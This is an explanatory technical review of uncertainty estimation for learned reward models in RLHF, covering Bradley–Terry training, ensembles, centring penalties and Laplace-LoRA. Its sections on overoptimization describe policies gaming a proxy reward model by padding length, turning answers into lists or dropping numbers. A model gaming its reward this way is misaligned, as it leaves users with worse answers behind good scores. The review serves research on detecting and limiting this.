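# Uncertainty estimates for learned reward and preference models, and how well posterior sampling scales

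## What it means for a reward model to be uncertain

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which estimates how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers of language models use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary. The score serves as a reward for training a language model or as a way to choose among several candidate answers, so errors in the score can lead to a worse model or a worse choice. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual kind of reward model gives no measure of how far to trust its score. Uncertainty estimation is the attempt to supply that measure. Most of its ideas come from Bayesian statistics, and it is difficult mainly because the networks are so large.

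### From comparisons to scores

The training data are comparisons in which an annotator, usually a person but sometimes another AI model, reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that comparisons are more practical to collect than ideal answers because people are often better at picking the stronger of two answers than at writing a strong one, and picking costs far less.

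The network is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number where the old one predicted the next word. To learn from comparisons it needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability of choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B, with r for the score,

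P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference between the two scores is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the margin, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, which complicates comparing scores across models. A reward model together with this formula is a preference model.

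Training adjusts the weights to make the annotators' choices probable. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal.

Developers then freeze the reward model and optimise against it. In reinforcement learning the language model, here called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for straying:

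average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from its starting point, and β controls how strongly that movement is penalized. Best-of-N needs no further training. It samples N responses from the language model, scores them, and returns the highest-scoring one.

### Two ways to arrive at 0.5

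A reward model may well return a preference probability of 0.5 both when annotators disagree and when its training data don't cover the comparison. For example, suppose a user asks for a short poem about autumn and gets two competent ones, one in rhyme and one in free verse. The training data contain many comparisons like this, and annotators split evenly on them. Another user asks, in Welsh, how to vent a rare type of industrial compressor, and gets one correct answer and one dangerous one. Any engineer would pick the correct answer, but nothing in the training data resembles either.

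For the poems, 0.5 is the correct answer. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the judgements, and a million more comparisons would not reduce it. For the compressor, 0.5 reflects a lack of data. That uncertainty is epistemic, and a few hundred comparisons by engineers would move the prediction close to 0 or 1. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, attribute epistemic uncertainty in large networks to the many settings of the weights that make similar predictions on the training comparisons but disagree on new inputs. Ordinary training keeps only one of those settings.

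The appendix to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, contains a standard formula for separating the two. Write p for the probability that one setting of the weights assigns to "A preferred to B". The variance of the annotator's choice then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of p across weight settings + average of p(1 − p).

The first part is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. If every plausible setting gives p = 0.5 for the poems, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If half the settings give 0.95 for the compressor and half give 0.05, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but about 0.20 of it is now epistemic. A single network can't distinguish these cases because it supplies only one value of p. It might also be one of the networks that give 0.95 to the dangerous answer, and then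 its output would show no sign of uncertainty.

The split also depends on what one assumes about the judgements. *RewardUQ* explains that under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, each response has one fixed true score and all the randomness is in the annotator's choice. Any uncertainty about the score is therefore epistemic. Some researchers instead assume that the score is random, and train the network to output its mean and variance. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) classes that variance as aleatoric and assigns the epistemic part to a distribution over the weights. So the error bar on a reward model's score may reflect how much annotators disagree rather than how little the training data cover.

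Gleave and Irving found that aleatoric uncertainty in a dataset of human comparisons between summaries varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to obscure epistemic uncertainty. They suspect this is why asking annotators to label the pairs with predicted preference probabilities closest to 0.5 improved their model no more than asking them to label random pairs.

### Averaging over the weights

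Bayesian statistics has a definition of epistemic uncertainty ready to use. Let w stand for all the weights of the reward model. The prior, φ(w), is a probability distribution over weights that one assumes before seeing any comparisons. The data then reweight it. If there are n comparisons and L(w) is the average loss at w, then exp(−n L(w)) is exactly the probability that the weights w assign to all the choices the annotators made, and the weight posterior is

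p(w | data) = φ(w) × exp(−n L(w)) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, write out this posterior for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with about nine billion weights, so the definition carries over to networks of a realistic size without change.

To predict a new comparison, one averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the posterior:

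P(A preferred to B | data) = ∫ σ(r(x, A; w) − r(x, B; w)) p(w | data) dw.

This average is the posterior predictive, and it averages probabilities rather than scores. If two equally plausible settings give margins of 6 and −2, the average margin is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, but the average of the two probabilities is only 0.56. Disagreement among the settings pulls the prediction towards 0.5. The spread of the margin across the posterior is the epistemic uncertainty about that pair.

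*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that averaging predictions over the posterior helps when many different settings of the network fit the data well but make different predictions. It also argues that one trained network does about as well when the posterior has a sharp peak and predictions barely change across it. A reward model plausibly faces the first situation on responses unlike its training data and the second on responses similar to it.

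Uncertainty defined this way does not capture bias in the comparisons. The average assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and that the data are too few to identify it, a point *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) makes in arguing that the average is not just another way of combining models. As comparisons accumulate, the posterior narrows towards the weights that fit them best, even if the comparisons are biased and those weights are wrong. Wang and colleagues cite figures showing that annotators in open preference datasets chose the longer response 56–63% of the time, and that reward models amplify this mild preference into a strong link between length and score. More comparisons from the same source would narrow the posterior around weights that favour length, and its spread would not reveal the error.

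The integral also can't be computed directly. It has no closed form for a neural network, and a grid with just two values per weight would have 2 to the power of nine billion points for the Gemma model, each needing a pass over the whole dataset. Even Z is unknown. The usual solution, which *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) states in its simplest form, is to replace the integral with a plain average over a modest number of weight settings drawn from the posterior, but drawing them is difficult.

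Researchers estimate a reward model's uncertainty in three ways. The first is to train several reward models, or several final layers on a shared network, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. The second is to train a single model and fit a Gaussian distribution around its weights, wide in directions where the loss hardly changes and narrow where it rises steeply. The third is to sample, adding random noise to the training steps so that the weights move through the posterior, and saving a copy from time to time. The overview of Bayesian methods in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) covers Gaussian fits and sampling, along with variational inference, which trains a simple distribution to resemble the posterior. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* defends training several models as an approximation to the same integral, though it looks like the least principled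 option. The paper's reason is that separately trained networks end up in quite different regions of good weights.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

This uncertainty matters more when a language model is optimised against a reward model, because optimisation shifts the responses being scored away from ordinary ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

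Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where the constants a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), after which further selection makes the responses worse. Larger reward models had smaller b, and so a later peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form using values of N up to 1,000, then tested it at N up to 60,000.

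Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the curve, and both are needed to produce it. Suppose first that each score is the true quality plus an independent error. The highest-scoring response out of many is then likely to have both high quality and a large positive error. If quality and error follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of the apparent gain comes from error, but true quality still rises with the score. They attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better among the training responses, the network learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any it trained on, and at those lengths the pattern no longer holds.

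Errors in the other direction do much less damage, because if the reward model scores a good response too low, best-of-N returns some other response and little is lost. The penalised objective given earlier has the same asymmetry. Its optimum multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(score/β). With β = 0.5, scoring a response one point too high makes it about 7.4 times as likely as it should be relative to the others, and scoring it one point too low makes it about 7.4 times less likely. A reward model whose errors average to zero on ordinary responses will therefore have large positive errors on the ones the optimised policy writes.

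The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to its starting point, but it penalizes distance whether or not the reward model's scores are reliable there. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not increase the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

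More data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and best-of-N up to 8,192. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The paper also derives an upper bound of the same form in a simplified model, and the bound holds for any method of using the comparisons. An uncertainty estimate cannot raise that bound, but it might keep the optimiser from going past the peak, where the gold score starts to fall.

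Both experiments define "true quality" as the score of a larger reward model, so neither measures the gap between what annotators mark and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work.

### What would make an estimate usable

An uncertainty estimate has to be larger where the reward model is wrong. A model's probabilities can match observed frequencies well on average even when its epistemic uncertainty is close to useless. Gleave and Irving's ensembles gave well-calibrated probabilities, but the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the actual error was at best 0.36. Hahami and colleagues set the same requirement on theoretical grounds, since a penalty for uncertainty helps only if the uncertainty reflects what the model has not learned.

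The uncertainty estimate also has to be reliable on unfamiliar responses, because optimisation produces them. Reliability on held-out comparisons from the training source is weak evidence of this.

An uncertainty estimate has to take little enough compute to be practical in training. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores every response the policy generates, so using ten reward models instead of one takes ten times the scoring compute unless they share most of their computation. Compute demands already limit the evidence, since *RewardUQ* covers networks of up to 32 billion parameters, but only up to 4 billion for its two most compute-intensive methods.

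An uncertainty estimate also has to improve a decision about which response to return, how much reward to give, or which pair to send to an annotator. It could meet the other three conditions and still fail this one if stopping the optimisation a little earlier would have worked just as well.

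## Training an ensemble of reward models

The most direct way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several and compare them. A developer decides what will differ between the members, trains each on the comparisons, and scores every new response with all of them. If K members give scores r₁, …, r_K, the ensemble's score is the mean r̄, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation

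u = √[ Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ].

Ensemble members can disagree only where their training produced different results, so an error they all share does not increase u. The important decision is therefore what to vary in training from one member to the next.

### What the members share

| What differs between members | What all members share |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Architecture, source of the pretraining text, comparisons |
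| Fine-tuning seed | The above, plus the pretrained weights from which training starts |
| Resampled comparisons | One pretrained model, the same annotators |
| LoRA adapter | Fixed pretrained weights, comparisons |
| Head only | The entire backbone, comparisons |

A developer with enough compute can pretrain a separate language model for each ensemble member. It takes far less compute to copy one pretrained model, give each copy a randomly initialised final layer, and fine-tune each with a different seed. Bootstrap resampling adds some variety by training each member on its own random sample of the comparisons. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small set of low-rank matrices for each member, which are added to those weights.

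A head-only ensemble needs the least compute and storage. The shared backbone turns the text into a vector once, and each member is a small network or a single linear layer that turns the vector into a score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten such heads with a total of 20,480 trainable weights. It takes up 9.34 GB on disk, while ten separate models would need about 90 GB.

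Heads that share a backbone cannot disagree about a difference that the backbone doesn't represent. Suppose the backbone maps the correct and the dangerous answer to the Welsh compressor question to the same vector, because its pretraining text contained little Welsh engineering. Each head then gives the two answers equal scores, so every margin is 0 and the margins have no spread. The ensemble returns a probability of 0.5 with no epistemic uncertainty, which would be the right output for the two autumn poems but is wrong here. In the experiments of *RewardUQ*, head ensembles depended heavily on the backbone. They benefited from one that already had reward-model training, and did worse than LoRA ensembles when the backbone was a general-purpose language model.

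Members that fine-tune all their weights can escape this limit, but they still inherit tendencies from the model they start from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The difference also appeared when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both bases with the same comparisons and settings. An ensemble built entirely on Gemma would share Gemma's leaning, and u would not reflect it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly reports that reward models rank text from their own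 base model slightly higher than other reward models do.

### Why the scores need centring

The standard deviation of the scores can be large even when the members agree completely on preferences. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on margins, so it stays the same if all of a member's scores for a prompt shift by a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose one member gives two responses the scores 2 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. The standard deviation is 2.12 for each response, yet the margin is 1 and the preference probability is 0.73 for both members.

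This spurious uncertainty can make a bound useless. *RewardUQ* computes the upper bound on the probability that one response is preferred from the top of that response's reward interval and the bottom of the other's. It computes the lower bound from the opposite ends. With intervals of one standard deviation on each side, the two members above would give a range of 0.04 to 0.99 for a probability on which they agree exactly. Taking the lowest or median score across members also fails, because the result depends on the constant each member happened to add.

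One remedy is a centring penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add this term to the loss:

η × average of (score of chosen response + score of rejected response)².

The penalty pulls the two scores of each training pair towards opposite sides of zero, so both members in the example would give 0.5 and −0.5. A small coefficient is enough, and Eisenstein and colleagues used η = 0.01. A large one would distort the margins wherever a prompt has more than two responses. For example, if the scores are 1, 0 and −1, adding a constant to all of them cannot make all three pairwise sums zero, so the penalty also shrinks the gaps between scores. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

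The penalty acts only on training prompts, so the members' constants may not match on an unfamiliar one. Measuring the spread on margins avoids the problem entirely. The developer computes each member's margin between two responses and takes the standard deviation of those margins, which is 0 in the example. This is easy with a pair to compare, but in reinforcement learning there is often only one response to score, so the developer has to choose a reference response to the same prompt and subtract its score.

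### Keeping the heads apart

Heads on a shared backbone can also become too similar during training. Linear heads on a frozen backbone always become identical if they are trained to convergence on the same comparisons with ordinary weight decay, the penalty that pulls all weights towards zero. The preference loss is convex in the weights of a linear head, and adding weight decay gives it exactly one minimum. Every head therefore converges to the same weights whatever its random start, and u is 0 everywhere.

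*RewardUQ* replaces weight decay with a penalty that ties each head to its own starting point:

(λ / d) × ‖θ_k − θ_k,init‖²,

where θ_k is the vector of the head's d weights, θ_k,init is its random initial value, and λ sets the strength. Suppose the backbone's vector has two features and the training pairs differ only in one of them. The comparisons determine each head's weight on that feature fairly well. They say nothing about the other feature, so three heads that started with weights of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 on it will keep them. Two new responses that differ by 1 in that feature alone get margins of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.65. With ordinary weight decay all three weights would shrink to 0, and the heads would agree that the feature doesn't matter.

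Where data are missing, the size of the uncertainty depends on how widely the developer spread the starting points, so their distribution acts as a kind of prior. *RewardUQ* applies the same penalty to LoRA adapters.

### A discouraging first result

Gleave and Irving tested ensembles of fine-tuned language models in 2022. They started from small versions of DeepMind's Gopher, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned every weight on human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each member started with its own random final layer and had its own bootstrap sample, in which every comparison received a weight of 2 or 0 with equal probability.

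The ensembles did not help choose which comparisons to label. Over a budget of 4,096 labels, picking the pairs on which the members' probabilities varied most improved accuracy no more than picking pairs at random, even though it should have avoided pairs that are merely noisy. Thompson sampling, which draws one member at random and takes the candidate it scores highest, did no better.

This could have happened because the uncertainty estimates were poor, because the selection rules made poor use of good estimates, or because all the comparisons were about equally informative. To test the estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model, the oracle, on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. For each comparison, they recorded the variance of the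 members' probabilities and the ensemble's error, measured as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

In this test, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and reached the maximum of 0.36 mentioned earlier only with 42. Even then, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrap resampling made no significant difference. Uncentred scores can't explain the weak correlation, because Gleave and Irving measured the variance of probabilities, which depend only on the margins between scores.

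Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Ensembles had worked well elsewhere, including for choosing comparisons in simulated robotics and Atari games, but most of that work used networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because the network stays close to its pretrained weights, which also leaves the members little room to differ. They concluded that several smaller pretrained models might give better uncertainty estimates than one large one. They had no direct evidence for this because they never varied the pretrained model, and they tested only summarisation.

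### Varying the pretraining seed

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, responding as a helpful assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

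The 25 models performed similarly on held-out data. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on the Reddit comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences became clear when they were used for optimising summaries. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average, while models from the same pretraining run scored them 2.63 and models from other pretraining runs scored them 2.35. Two models from the same run chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two from different runs.

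Models fine-tuned from one pretrained model therefore share errors that separately pretrained models can reveal. They still differ from one another, and they differed more at larger sizes. At 3 billion parameters, changing only the fine-tuning seed produced about 47% of the drop from 2.88 to 2.35, compared with 27% of the corresponding drop at 220 million parameters. The share also rose with size on the assistant task, from 36% to 59%.

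Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used the mean score to choose a response in best-of-N sampling. A larger T5 reward model, with about 11 billion parameters, judged the responses. The table gives the share of prompts on which the larger model preferred the chosen response to one from the unoptimised language model, for reward models with 3 billion parameters.

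| Task | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant responses, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The judge had trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and could share their errors, so they repeated the test with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, prompting it to choose the better response. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single models. Varying the pretraining seed gave a significant further gain on summaries but not on assistant responses.

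Reinforcement learning gave similar but less consistent results. With the weakest KL penalty on the summary task, the judge's average score for the policy was 1.43 with a single 770-million-parameter reward model, 1.56 with the mean of five fine-tuning seeds, and 2.04 with the mean of five pretraining seeds. At 3 billion parameters the scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so varying the pretraining seed added almost nothing. When the ensemble used the median at that size, varying the pretraining seed still raised the score from 2.21 to 2.43.

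These gains came mostly from averaging. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, the obvious way to use disagreement, gave 89.5% on the Reddit summaries, compared with 90.0% for the mean alone. The experiment shows that more varied members make a better average, but not whether their disagreement tracks their errors, which Gleave and Irving had measured.

All the members shared some errors, even when they were pretrained separately. About 8% of the assistant responses in the comparison data were lists, but about half of the policy's responses were lists after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries optimised for factual consistency became short and dropped their numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. The Reddit comparisons favoured length and copying only slightly,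 but every member extrapolated that preference in the same way, so their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) saved labels with an ensemble whose members share nearly all their parameters. It put many heads on one 7-billion-parameter backbone, kept each head close to its random initial weights, and trained the network to judge whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct. Choosing which solutions to label by uncertainty matched the accuracy of training on all 100,000 with half the labels, and the benefit of adding heads levelled off at about 32. Gleave and Irving's failure to save labels therefore does not generalise to every setting. However, the labels here probably had less aleatoric uncertainty than the human judgements of summaries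 that Gleave and Irving used, because whether a step is correct has a definite answer and an AI model did the labelling. The best selection rule used both the disagreement between heads and how close their average prediction was to 0.5, and it outperformed either signal alone.

The most precise measurement of what shared training costs comes from next-word prediction. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained character-level language models that branched from a common checkpoint and then went through the remaining data in different orders. They measured disagreement by how much pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss. Compared with fully independent runs, the members lost this share of their disagreement:

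share lost ≈ 0.857 × (fraction of training shared)^0.445.

Branching halfway through training loses about 63%, and branching with 10% of training left loses about 82%. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model branch even later, because the preference comparisons are a tiny fraction of all the training text. They also switch to a new task when they branch, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

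LoRA reduced disagreement further. Pairs of adapters disagreed a half to a quarter as much as pairs that trained all their weights from the same checkpoint. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) had similarly reported that plain LoRA ensembles of reward models gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates. It attributes this to a lack of diversity and adds a training term that pushes the adapters apart. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a different diversity penalty on their language models, disagreement rose, but each member's predictions became worse, which largely cancelled the gain from pooling them. Forcing members apart may therefore create disagreement that has little to do with missing data.

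Separate pretraining is no guarantee of independent errors either. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models that judge pairs of responses directly. Two judges that differed only in their fine-tuning seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance only as much as

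n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than about 2.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.375, and about 4.2 at 0.24. But three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56, and together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They were right 91–93% of the time, so they made few mistakes, but they tended to make the same ones. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause.

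Experiments on T5 and on next-word prediction support a modest form of Gleave and Irving's conjecture, that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are more alike than separately pretrained ones. Separate pretraining does not fix the problem, though, because the members can still learn the same errors from the same comparisons or from similar text.

The direct evidence on reward models also stops at 3 billion parameters, where the advantage of separate pretraining already looked smaller on some measures. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) leaves a comparison of fine-tuning seeds, pretraining seeds and different architectures to future work. It recommends measuring how the members' errors vary together on responses the policy produces, since members from different families may still fail on the same responses.

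### Averaging the weights instead

Combining several reward models can also improve the score without providing any uncertainty estimate. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained model and averages their weights into a single network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. If the members are linear heads on the same frozen backbone, the averaged weights give exactly the mean of their scores. For full networks the match is only approximate, and averaging weights could easily produce a network that performs badly. *WARM* relies on the observation that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay linearly connected, meaning that the networks on the straight line between their weights also perform well.

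Weight averaging thus benefits from the closeness between ensemble members that Gleave and Irving blamed for poor uncertainty estimates. The averaged network also returns only one score, so it doesn't show how much the members disagreed.

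## Estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained model. It measures how far the weights can move before the fit to the comparisons gets noticeably worse. An ensemble of linear heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons shows no uncertainty, because the heads all end at the same weights, even though nearby weights may fit almost as well.

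### The Laplace approximation on a linear head

Suppose a frozen backbone turns each response into a vector z, and a linear head with weights θ gives the response the score θ·z. The margin between two responses is then θ·d, where d is the difference between their vectors. The prior on each weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, where λ is the prior precision.

The developer first trains the head by minimising

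Σ −log σ(θ·dᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

where dᵢ is the chosen response's vector minus the rejected one's in comparison i. The minimum θ̂ is the peak of the weight posterior. Most training code averages the loss over the n comparisons, and the coefficient on ‖θ‖²/2 must then be multiplied by n to give λ. A coefficient of 0.01 with 100 comparisons corresponds to a prior precision of 1.

The next step is to compute the curvature of this loss at θ̂, which is the matrix

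H = Σ wᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI, with wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the predicted probability of the choice the annotator made. Each comparison adds curvature only in the direction in which its two responses differ, and adds most when the model finds the choice close. Near its minimum the loss is roughly a quadratic bowl, so the posterior is roughly a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. The margin between two new responses then has

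variance = dᵀH⁻¹d.

Take a head with two features, a prior precision of 1, and 100 comparisons whose responses differ by 1 in feature 1 and not at all in feature 2. Suppose training gives feature 1 a weight of 1. Feature 2 gets a weight of 0, because only the prior acts on it. For simplicity, let every wᵢ be 0.25, its largest possible value (at a margin of 1 the exact value is 0.20, which changes little). Then

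H = diag(100 × 0.25 + 1, 0 + 1) = diag(26, 1).

The margin of a new pair that differs by 1 in feature 1 has a standard deviation of √(1/26) = 0.20. For a pair that differs by 1 in feature 2, the standard deviation is 1.0, the same as under the prior.

The averaged preference probability barely reflects this. For example, one pair might differ by 1 in feature 1 only, and another by 1 in both features. Both have a predicted margin of 1, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 1.02. Averaging the Bradley–Terry probability over the Gaussian gives 0.73 for the first pair and 0.70 for the second, so a fivefold difference in standard deviation changes the probability by only 0.03. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the margins to 0.80 and −0.02. A developer who wants to act on the uncertainty therefore has to keep the standard deviation as a separate output.

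*RewardUQ* uses this method, which did best in most of its comparisons, but computes the uncertainty of a single score, √(zᵀH⁻¹z). This brings back the problem that centring addressed for ensembles. Suppose a third feature encodes the prompt's topic and equals 5 for every response to that prompt. The feature cancels in every difference, so the preference comparisons provide no information about its weight. If each of the two responses above is compared with a reference response that has zeros in features 1 and 2, the margins have standard deviations of 0.20 and 1.02, but the scores of the two responses have standard deviations of 5.00 and 5.10.

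*RewardUQ* also leaves out the weights wᵢ. They depend on θ, so a developer who keeps adding comparisons would have to recompute the whole sum each time θ changes. Without the weights, the 26 in the example becomes 101, and the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.10 along feature 1 but stays at 1.0 along feature 2. Multiplying every uncertainty by a constant can correct the overall size, but not the ratio between directions.

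The method takes little compute. With 4,096 features, H has about 17 million entries, and the developer needs to run the backbone over the training data only once.

### From the head to LoRA adapters

*Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) extends the approximation to every weight in a LoRA adapter, a method called Laplace-LoRA. A network's output is not linear in these weights, so the method linearizes it around their trained values. For a reward model, the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights then replaces z. If g is the difference between the gradients for two responses, the variance of their margin is gᵀH⁻¹g.

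The obstacle is the size of H. A rank-8 adapter on Llama 2 7B has about 6 million weights, so H would have about 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues use a Kronecker-factored approximation, which ignores correlations between layers. It builds each layer's block of H from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. One of these two matrices can still be 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the pretrained weight matrix, so they store it in low-rank form.

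A simpler approximation keeps only the diagonal of H, but it can miss the most important uncertainty. Suppose that in the 100 comparisons above, features 1 and 2 always differ together, as they might if the longer answer were always more accurate. The data then determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference. For a new pair in which one answer is longer and the other more accurate, the full matrix gives a standard deviation of 1.41, while the diagonal alone gives 0.28. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the diagonal version did not consistently improve calibration.

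Laplace-LoRA was tested on models answering multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, not on reward models. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points. The last column gives the error on law questions for a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

| Method | Winogrande-small | OpenBookQA | Law, after OpenBookQA |
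|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 31.2 | 16.1 | 35.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 29.4 | 15.0 | 34.2 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 24.7 | 13.3 | 32.7 |
| Laplace, output layer only | 22.8 | 15.8 | 33.6 |
| Laplace, all adapter weights | 2.1 | 6.4 | 24.7 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the gain on familiar questions came almost entirely from better-calibrated probabilities. Fitting the approximation ten times during training added 2–14% to the running time, but one fit at the end is enough. Memory use rose by 1–5%.

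Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment with a validation set and compared Laplace-LoRA with a simpler correction, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. On Winogrande-small, this correction reduced calibration error from 30.8 to 12.8, compared with 7.8 for Laplace-LoRA, and it did better than Laplace-LoRA on one of the other five datasets. Because the constant is the same for every question, it contains no information about which questions the training data cover. Much of the improvement in calibration is therefore possible without knowing where training data are missing, which is the information a reward model's uncertainty has to provide.

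Laplace-LoRA beat every alternative on law questions (last column of the table), but its error was still nearly four times as large as on familiar questions. Optimised responses are also unfamiliar, so its error may be larger on them too.

### A test with best-of-N

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied Laplace-LoRA to a reward model, following the design of Gao and colleagues. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two responses to each training prompt, and the gold model labelled the better one. A 70-million-parameter Pythia reward model then learned from these labels through a rank-8 adapter.

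For the test they sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Selecting the best of 12,500 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 from the original language model, by the usual formula log N − (N − 1)/N. They replaced the score r with one of two penalised scores,

r − k√Λ or r − kΛ,

where Λ is the Laplace variance of the score and k ranged from 1 to 30.

Without a penalty, the gold score of the selected responses started to fall at large N. Either penalty improved the results considerably, and the variance penalty may have worked slightly better. Very large values of k hurt the standard-deviation penalty more. An ensemble of reward models also clearly beat the single model, and adding Laplace penalties to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues present these results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. They write in their conclusion that the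 method also helps in reinforcement learning, but they report experiments only on best-of-N.

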